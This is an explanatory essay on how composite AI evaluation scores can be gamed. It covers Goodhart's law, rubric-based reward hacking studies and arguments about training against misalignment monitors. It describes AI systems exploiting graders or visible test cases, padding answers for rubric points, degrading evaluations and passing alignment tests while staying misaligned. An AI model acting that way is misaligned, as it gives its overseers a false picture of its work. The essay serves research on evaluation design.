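# Gaming composite AI evaluation scores when the component metrics can be observed

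## Composite scores, Goodhart's law and the claim to be tested

A composite score combines several measurements into one number. University league tables use composite scores, as do many AI leaderboards, which might combine a model's results on ten tests. The people who build such a score usually care about a quality that no test fully captures, such as how capable a language model is or how good its advice is. This quality is the true goal, and each test is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The proxies that go into a composite are its components.

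Once a metric matters, somebody has a reason to raise it, and they can often do so without advancing the true goal. One common safeguard is to observe some metrics without optimising them. Developers compute and read these metrics but never train a system on them or reward it for them. Optimising a metric means changing a system, its outputs or its instructions because the change raises the metric. The hope is that metrics that are only observed stay trustworthy, and that a composite of them is therefore hard to game.

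### How a composite works, and how it moves

Most composites are weighted averages:

S = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + ... + wk·mk

Here m1 to mk are the component scores, on a common scale, and w1 to wk are their weights, which add up to 1. A point gained on a component with a weight of 0.15 adds as much to S as three points on a component with a weight of 0.05, and a gain on one component can cover a loss on another. (Some composites work differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that places the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.)

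A prominent public example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which took effect in November 2026 and combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of the evaluations, AA-Briefcase, simulates office projects that run over several weeks and produces an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons. To put this rating on the same scale as the other components, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model with a rating of 1,000 gets 0.25 on this component, which has a weight of 15% and so adds 3.75 points to the 100-point index.

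A composite score depends on the version of the index as well as on the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Willison's weblog post *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quoted the company's launch-day assessment, in which Astra scored 61, level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, on which Astra led Sol by four points. By 9 September Artificial Analysis was using version 4.3, on which Astra scored 53, six points ahead of Sol, level with Fable 5.1 and five points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3.

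Within six days the level had dropped by eight points, a tie had become a clear lead, and two models had swapped places. The set of tests and their weights had changed. Artificial Analysis had published the weights of version 4.1 in June 2026. Here they are in per cent, beside those of two later versions.

| Component | What it tests | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Real-world work tasks | 20 | 10 | – |
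| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | – | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | Conversational agents in banking | 14 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (2.1, then 4.0) | Command-line tasks | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | – | – | 15 |
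| Humanity's Last Exam (then HLE-Diamond) | Hard exam questions | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 6 | – | – |
| CritPt (then v2, hard subset) | Physics reasoning | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Knowledge | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not inventing answers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | – | 10 | 5 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | – |

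Because the formula is linear, the gap between two models is the weighted sum of their gaps on the components, so we can estimate roughly where Astra's six points came from. Artificial Analysis measured a lead of 19.2 percentage points over Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which adds 1.9 index points at a weight of 10%. Astra's hallucination rate was 51% against Sol's 92%, and that 41-point difference adds about two more at a weight of 5%, bringing the total to about four of the six. GDPval-AA v2, on which Astra did somewhat worse than its predecessor, had lost half its weight.

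Other models' scores changed too. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1.1, and 51 on version 4.3. Version 4.1.1 was only a patch that replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one test. It changed most scores by less than one point but raised one model's by 2.7. Astra's score later went up again, to 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a model page that lists the components of version 5. For comparisons across years, the company estimates a separate Progress Index on a scale meant to stay consistent over time.

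These scores changed without any action by developers, so the changes are not gaming. But they show how much a composite depends on the choice of tests, weights and graders. A developer who knows those choices also knows where the score can be raised with the least effort. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, recommends reporting capability, robustness and the developer's disclosures separately instead of combining them into a single safety score.

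### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

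Goodhart described a tendency and named its cause, which is pressure from someone who wants to control something. The popular version instead treats a measure as either a target or not a target. Under Campbell's law, a related principle, a social indicator becomes more corrupted the more it is used in decisions. By that wording, a metric could become corrupted even if no one had declared it a target, as long as people acted on it.

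Manheim and Garrabrant tried to make the idea precise. A regulator (anyone who uses a metric to make decisions) has a true goal G but can see only a proxy M, so they keep whatever scores at least c on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen. Their own examples involve wind gauges and schoolteachers, but the AI examples below illustrate the same mechanisms.

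Regressional Goodhart is the plainest. Suppose the metric is the true quality plus random noise, M = G + noise. Whoever picks the highest scores picks good quality and good luck together. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution around zero, the expected quality of an item that scores M is

M × (variance of G) / (variance of G + variance of noise)

so with equal variances only half of a high score is real. A lab that trains twenty versions of a model and ships the top scorer will find the winner a bit disappointing afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of metric avoids this, as long as the metric is inexact.

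In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracked the goal over the ordinary range, where people checked it, but selection pushes it to extremes where nobody did. A wind gauge that reads too low in a hurricane is one example. In AI evaluation, longer answers may well be more thorough when all the answers run to a page or two, but we can infer little from this about an answer of forty pages.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone intervenes in a way that moves the metric without moving the goal. For example, a lab can raise a model's exam scores by drilling it on the multiple-choice format, without increasing its knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example with two school tests whose results correlate. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, the correlation is likely to fall, because a trait that used to drive both results has changed. This is probably a reason to be cautious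 about relying on agreement among the components of a composite score.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The leaderboard equivalent is a developer who tunes one variant of a model for the ranking and sells customers another.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, which means choosing among finished things by their score without changing how they were produced. Causal effects need an intervention. In real cases the four effects often occur together and are hard to tell apart from the outside. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a falling correlation or an inflated benchmark result is only a symptom, and that assigning it to a category takes separate evidence of the mechanism.

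### Reward hacking and its relatives

The old problem takes a new form in AI training, where the score can directly change the system's behavior. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Reward hacking means raising the measured score by exploiting its errors or omissions, without the improvement the score was meant to bring. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Many writers use the terms as synonyms, and they differ mostly in emphasis, since a specification can be a plain English instruction without a numerical score.

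Ulurmak and Kurban cite two sets of examples. Krakovna and colleagues collected cases of specification gaming across reinforcement learning systems, enough to suggest a recurring pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, described systems that exploited the evaluation infrastructure or visible test cases instead of completing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the METR cases as examples under particular conditions, which do not show how common the behaviour is.

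AI models now do much of the scoring, which has given rise to another term, the gold judge. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judge models. One of the three decides whether the work passes each item on a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response), and the same judge always handles the same item so that results stay comparable. If such a judge also supplies the reward in training, as happens when developers train a system on rubric scores, the system can learn the judge's blind spots, and the judge's own scores are unlikely to reveal this. Researchers therefore use a gold judge, a stronger or independent judge that checks the one supplying the reward. Despite the name, a gold judge can be wrong, even in the same places as the judge it checks, so its scores should be treated as a second opinion and not as ground truth.

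### What "observable" can mean

People who call a metric observable may mean that somebody reports the score, that outsiders know the scoring rule (the components, the weights and the instructions to the judges), or that outsiders can read the test items.

Artificial Analysis publishes every total score in its Intelligence Index, along with the weights, the names of the judge models and the exact wording of many prompts, but it withholds a large share of the test items. Private questions or answers accounted for 45% of the weight in version 4.3, up from 40% in version 4.2 and 20% in version 4.1. Some tests are only partly private. For CritPt, the physics test, only the solutions are private, and models' answers go to an official grading server.

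The risk of gaming also depends on who can see the component metrics. A developer can read the published scores and weights, work out which component is lowering a model's total, and tune the model on any public test items. Members of the public, including buyers and journalists, mostly read the total and the ranking. They don't change the models, but they do choose which ones to pay for.

Unlike the other observers, the AI system can observe its own evaluation. Some of what it knows may come from its training text. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so Astra could have learned the rules of version 4.0, which dates from January, but is unlikely to have learned those of version 4.3. A system can also get information while it works. In AA-Briefcase, it receives a task and source files in a sandbox without internet access, so it cannot look up the methodology.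 It gets no feedback during the task, but it learns from its prompt that its work will be graded and that anything it doesn't submit properly will not count.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for observing without optimising comes to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Only pressure on a metric spoils it.
2. Looking at a metric puts no pressure on it.
3. So components that people observe but do not optimise stay valid, and a composite of them resists gaming.

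A component is "valid" here if it still tracks the true goal about as well as it did when first checked, even if imperfectly. Premise 1 is close to Goodhart's own sentence, in which an already observed regularity collapses once pressure is placed on it. Common sense supports Premise 2, since reading a thermometer does not noticeably warm the room. The step to the composite adds that someone who wants to raise S without raising the true goal has to inflate several valid components at once, or inflate one so much that its weight makes up for the rest. The same reasoning underlies the use of a held-out metric, which developers keep out of training and consult only to check the result.

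Artificial Analysis does not rely on this argument in its pure form. One reason it gave for moving weight to private test sets was that the change reduces labs' ability to game evaluations. The company evidently expects pressure on its component metrics, although it only uses them for measurement and does not train models. Such pressure might arise in four ways.

Training on a metric is the obvious way to optimize for it, and the argument rules this out. That prohibition has to hold in practice, though, and a metric can influence training unintentionally, for instance when test questions appear in the training text or when the reward is another metric with the same weaknesses.

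Selection does not affect training. A developer trains several models, compares their scores on a metric that wasn't used to make them, and releases the one with the highest score. Customers do something similar when they buy from the top of a leaderboard. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic setup, with its threshold c, describes this situation.

A component metric can also influence a model through developers' repeated adjustments, without a reward signal connecting the two. An engineer reads a component score, changes the training data or the system's instructions, reads the score again, and keeps the change if the score went up. The engineer might sincerely describe each reading as only a check.

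The remaining route is the system's own behavior while it works. A system can tailor its output to a judge even on a metric that nobody has ever used in training, selection or adjustment. To do so, it needs some information about how the judge will score the output, or a guess, and some tendency to act on it.

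## How a composite score rises while the work gets worse

Developers can raise a composite score without improving the work, even if every component measures exactly what it should. One way is compensation, in which points on an easy component make up for missing points on a hard one. The other is omission, in which developers neglect a quality that no component measures, because maintaining it adds nothing to the score.

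### Cheap points and expensive points

Suppose a company scores an AI assistant's answers on correctness, completeness and clarity, each from 0 to 100. Its composite score weights these at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Users mostly need correct answers, so the weights in the true goal are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One unit of effort, perhaps a week of a team's time, adds either 1 point of correctness or 4 points of clarity.

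Ten units spent on correctness raise the correctness score by 10 points, which adds 10 × 0.4 = 4 to the composite and 10 × 0.8 = 8 to the true value. Ten units spent on clarity raise the clarity score by 40 points, which adds 40 × 0.3 = 12 to the composite and 40 × 0.1 = 4 to the true value. A team that follows the composite will therefore work on clarity, which raises the composite three times as much as working on correctness would but gives users half the gain.

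Users are still a little better off than before, but they end up worse off if the team takes the ten units from work that was keeping correctness up. If correctness then drops by 10 points, the composite rises by 12 − 4 = 8 while the true value falls by 8 − 4 = 4.

The answers really are clearer, and an independent test of clarity would confirm it, so no component has been inflated. This is a problem for the last step of the argument for observing without optimising, which concludes that a composite of valid components resists gaming. The composite can mislead even when all three components are valid, because it counts 40 points of clarity as three times as valuable as 10 points of correctness, when they are worth half as much to users.

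Better weights would help, but the designer has to get them nearly right. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a unit of effort raises the composite score by 0.5 if spent on correctness and 0.4 if spent on clarity, so the team works on correctness. If a new technique then adds 6 points of clarity per unit of effort, working on clarity raises the score by 0.6 and the team switches to it, although a unit of effort is still worth more to users when spent on correctness (0.8 against 0.6).

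### Minimums and groups

The designer could also combine the components differently, either by reporting only the lowest one or by sorting them into groups and giving credit for a group only if the assistant passes everything in it. Suppose the assistant starts with 50 on correctness, 70 on completeness and 60 on clarity. Under the group rule, it earns 70 points if correctness and completeness both reach 60, and another 30 if clarity reaches 60.

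| Rule | Start | After ten units on clarity | After ten units on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 59 | 71 | 63 |
| Minimum | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Groups | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| True value | 53 | 57 | 61 |

Both alternatives now favour correctness, but this depends on the assistant's starting scores. The minimum is always the lowest component score, however little that component matters. If the assistant starts with 70 on correctness, 80 on completeness and 50 on clarity, putting ten units into clarity raises the minimum from 50 to 70. Putting them into correctness leaves the minimum at 50, even though that would still help users twice as much.

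Under the group rule, raising correctness from 50 to 59 takes nine units of effort but adds nothing to the composite score, so a team that improves in small steps sees no sign of progress. A high score in one group can also still compensate for a low score in another. An assistant with a clarity score of 40 could gain the 30 points for clarity with five units of effort, without improving correctness.

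Neither the average nor the minimum of the component scores accounts for a quality that no component measures. This would include whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know something, if users care about that but no component measures it.

### When a proxy can mislead

The example is an instance of a general definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They work with reinforcement learning, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

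J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

If J1 is the proxy and J2 the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The two ways of using ten units fit this definition, because switching from correctness to clarity raises the composite gain from 4 to 12 and lowers the true gain from 8 to 4. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose all three rooms matter equally to the owner, who rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This omission is harmless in their sense, because switching from one set of clean rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, a clean attic earns a higher proxy reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, even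 though the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen.

Wrong weights can do the same damage even when the score includes every component. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely reward them equally. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that a policy can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem applies to the set of all policies if that includes policies that choose actions partly at random. It also applies to the set of all policies that come close to the best possible reward, so considering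 only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

The reason is geometric and also applies to weighted averages. Each set of weights defines a direction of improvement in the space of component scores. If two sets define different directions, some change in the components raises one weighted average and lowers the other. When both sets add up to 1, the directions differ unless the weights are identical. So if developers could adjust the components freely, they could hack any composite whose weights were even slightly wrong.

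Real developers can't adjust components freely, and the theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. As long as the policies do not all behave alike, there is always a useful proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and is still unhackable. But they prove only that such a proxy exists, and a company's composite may not be one.

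The definition is also strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever find that pair. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that could in principle solve climate change. Doing so would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, so it would count towards hackability, although nobody needs to worry about it. They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

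*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the goal. Some researchers keep the definition and shrink the set of policies instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy. That guarantee is useful when choosing between the two, but it doesn't cover other policies.

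For a composite score, the theorem is best read as a warning that the score can rise while the work gets worse. Whether this happens depends on what developers or training processes can change and how difficult those changes are.

### Where the effort goes

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) build costs into a model of omission. They borrow from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure.

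In the model, the quality of an AI system's work has N dimensions and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system has a fixed budget of effort, and effort on any one dimension has diminishing returns. It behaves as if it gave each dimension an effective weight:

- covered by the evaluation: λ × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)
- not covered: (1 − λ) × (true weight)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the system's behaviour. At λ = 0 the distortion would vanish, which fits the premise that only pressure distorts a metric. But the model takes λ as given, so it can't show whether observing a metric is enough to raise λ.

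Under the first proposition, dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than they would under the best use of the same budget, and they get less whenever both the actual and the best allocation put some effort into every dimension. The total true value is therefore lower than it could have been, but it need not decline. A system with a growing budget might improve on every dimension, including the neglected ones, and still fall short of what it could have achieved. Neglected dimensions can also benefit from work on related ones, for instance if careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but they expect some of it to remain as long as the overlap is imperfect.

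They also propose a distortion index, which is the effective weight divided by the true weight. Developers could estimate it before releasing a system. In the AI assistant example with λ = 0.5, correctness has an effective weight of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and an index of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Clarity has an effective weight of 0.2 and an index of 2. Admitting ignorance, which the composite leaves out, has an index of 0.5 whatever its true weight.

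The index seems useful as a rough guide to which qualities will get too much or too little attention. Wang and Huang also claim that, if effort is equally productive on every dimension, a higher index means more effort. In the example, though, correctness would get more effort than clarity despite having a lower index, because its effective weight is three times as large.

The second proposition is about AI agents that use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and so do many pairs of tools (whether the agent passes the output of one to the other properly). If every pair matters, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions, 20 tools at least 210 and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluators who measure three dimensions per tool would cover at most 55%, 29% and 6% of these. The covered share goes to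 zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

This counting argument is sound given its assumptions, but it gives a trivial interaction between two tools the same weight as a critical one. Wang and Huang also conclude that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, but their first proposition proves only that a loss exists, not that it grows.

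A single judge could look at the whole piece of work and so cover every dimension at once, but its score would have to reflect the dimensions in the right proportions. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback. This objection is not very convincing, because the true value in their own model is also a single number, and a system that maximised it would have no distortion.

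So far the evaluation itself stays fixed. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to degrade it. An agent could do this without tampering with the judge's code, by producing work that is harder to assess, such as work that is longer or more intricate. They reason that ordinary work has diminishing returns, so beyond some level of capability an agent gains more by weakening the evaluation than by improving the work. Their second conjecture is that, over some range, greater capability could then leave the people who rely on the agent worse off.

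They haven't proved either conjecture. Both require the additional assumption that the evaluation's coverage stays the same or shrinks as agents become more capable. The argument for a threshold also depends on how the net benefit of degrading the evaluation changes with capability, which they haven't worked out in general.

### Rubrics as rewards

Training with rubrics directly optimises a composite reward, usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Two studies from 2026 found that medical answers got worse under such training, but they explain the decline differently.

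In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The reward came from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models not used in the training checked the results.

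This design separates the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for judge errors by having the panel apply the training judge's rubric to the same answers. They looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing the panel's preferences with and without it.

The weak judge made more errors as training went on. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer merely implied, and accepted a related point in place of the required one.

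The stronger judge did not solve the problem with the rubric. In the medical run that used this judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when scoring with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when scoring without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating dropped by about one point.

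Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that their rubrics leave out some of the ways an answer can go wrong, because listing them all is harder than listing what a good answer should contain. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on criteria about errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became nearly three times as long.

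These numbers also fit compensation, because the rubrics gave their criteria about errors so little weight that the model could lose those points and easily make them up elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they had the budget for only one training run per condition. The panel may also share some errors with the training judges. Even when the panel worked without the rubric, its instructions told it to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it may have widened the gap in favour of the untrained model.

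### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests compensation directly by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how they are combined. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical prompts that typically had 20 to 30 criteria each, and repeated each main condition three times. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on broader criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

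With the usual weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user said only that their baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. In another case, it advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about as much as the deletion did. A model could therefore gain points easily and lose almost none by omitting essential advice, much as in the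 example of clarity and correctness.

They then trained the smaller model with several variants of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
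| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A group adds to the score only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three criteria and an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first two. Meeting the third then adds, on average, only a quarter of the group's weight to the score.

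The study proposes ProRubric, a method that rewrites the criteria as two to five broader requirements. Each has a failure clause that cancels all credit for that requirement under a condition such as delaying urgent care.

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. This may have failed because only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, and the rest still offered plenty of easy points.

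In the successful variants, the judge no longer scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Strict pass-or-fail groups aren't essential, since a variant of ProRubric with partial credit did about as well (36.3), and so did a single overall score for the whole checklist. Strictness can also leave the training process with nothing to compare. When the researchers merged everything into one pass-or-fail requirement, all the sampled answers to a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time.

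Omitted criteria also mattered. Adding a single criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user raised appropriateness under the weighted sum by 8.2 points, close to the 8.9 points gained by grouping the existing criteria. ProRubric with the extra criterion did better than either change alone, so the two explanations are compatible. However, the extra criterion comes close to describing what the clinicians' criteria test, so some of its benefit may come from training towards the test.

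None of these repairs restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still combines its separate requirements in a weighted sum, so the model could raise its score by adding material to satisfy one requirement while failing another. The model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Researchers have proposed other changes to the weighted sum. Lv and colleagues (2026) withhold credit for a criterion when the answer fails its prerequisites, and a method called Rubric Dropout leaves out criteria at random during training.

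The measured drop in appropriateness depends on which model judges it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the AI model that produced the scores in the table, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). By its scores, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. A judge from the same model family as the training judge scored the drop at only 8.2 points.

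The effect also varied by subject. On a separate set of four general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and only ProRubric's rewritten requirements made a clear difference. The same weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that models trained on writing may work the added material into the text instead of putting it at the end, but does not establish the cause.

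## Training on a metric compared with selecting by it

In the rubric studies, the researchers trained their models on the composite score itself. They could instead have trained on something else and used the score only to select which finished model to keep. Most developers who observe a metric do at least this, since there is little point in reading a score that never changes a decision. If selection damages a metric as much as training does, then letting developers observe a metric but not train on it does very little to protect it in practice.

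### Discarding the models that fail

Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that training on a metric is very different from selecting by it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post about which metrics belong in AI training, takes up his example. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In the example, the developers' true goal is alignment, meaning that an AI system has the aims they intended. They have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to evade because a small change to the parameters of a misaligned model that fails can make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

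Suppose the developers keep the test out of training. They pick an idea at random, train a model and test it. If it fails, they throw it away and start again with another random idea. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

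Each model passes with probability 0.18, so the developers need about 5.6 attempts on average (1 / 0.18). A model that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first.

Now suppose the developers add to the training objective a penalty for failing the test. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and the shortest way for a misaligned model to avoid the penalty is to pass the test while staying misaligned. If every model ends up passing, the developers learn nothing from a pass, and the chance that a model is aligned is still the 10% they started with. MacDermott concedes that this half of the argument is not a calculation, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

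He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and whoever manages it probably speaks French. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster one corner before the spot where he stands, so the first person to walk past it looks up the translation before reaching him.

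MacDermott concludes that using a misalignment detector to check finished models is a good idea and that training on one is "doomed". The first conclusion is stronger than the argument for observing without optimising requires, because the developers act on every test result. The test still tracks alignment as well as it did at the start, since discarding a model doesn't affect how the next one is made. Only the regressional Goodhart effect remains. Half of the passing models are misaligned, but the developers can work out that proportion in advance.

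### When developers learn from the failures

The 50% figure depends on developers drawing blindly from their list, which few real developers do. MacDermott acknowledges that they use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. He still sees a lot of trial and error in the process, and he considers overfitting to validation data a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data, though he gives no figures for this.

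Suppose the developers use each failure to decide what to change in the next model. Some of their changes remove the cause of the misalignment, and others only remove the symptom that the test detected. If most changes only remove symptoms, more misaligned models pass while the share of aligned models stays at 10%.

| Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Average attempts | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
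|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 30% | 36% | 2.8 | 25% |
| 50% | 54% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1 | 10% |

In the last row, the developers are back at 10%, the same result as training on the test, although they never trained on it. They might easily mistake this decline for progress because their models pass sooner and sooner.

Developers study failures because they hope to build more aligned models. If 30% of misaligned models pass, the share of aligned models has to rise from 10% to 25% to bring the chance that a passing model is aligned back up to 50%. If 90% pass, it has to rise to 50%. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the developers do with a failure. Tracing it to a faulty part of the training data and repairing that part should mostly increase the share of aligned models, while trying variations until a model passes will mostly produce misaligned models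 that pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that the odds on the next attempt depend on how far back the developers restart the training and how much they can learn about what went wrong.

### Objections to the example

One reader objected that the ideas on the list would not succeed or fail independently, because many would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard. MacDermott agreed that his method only helps when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

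This concession matters more than it may seem. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment. But each failure is now evidence against every idea, so the chance falls to 10% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to about 1% if it comes on the third. Developers who keep trying will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so over all such cases the passing model is aligned 10% of the time. Selection then gives them no advantage over training on the test, unless they take the number of failures into account. For this reason alone, a developer who reports that a model passed a test should also report how many models failed first.

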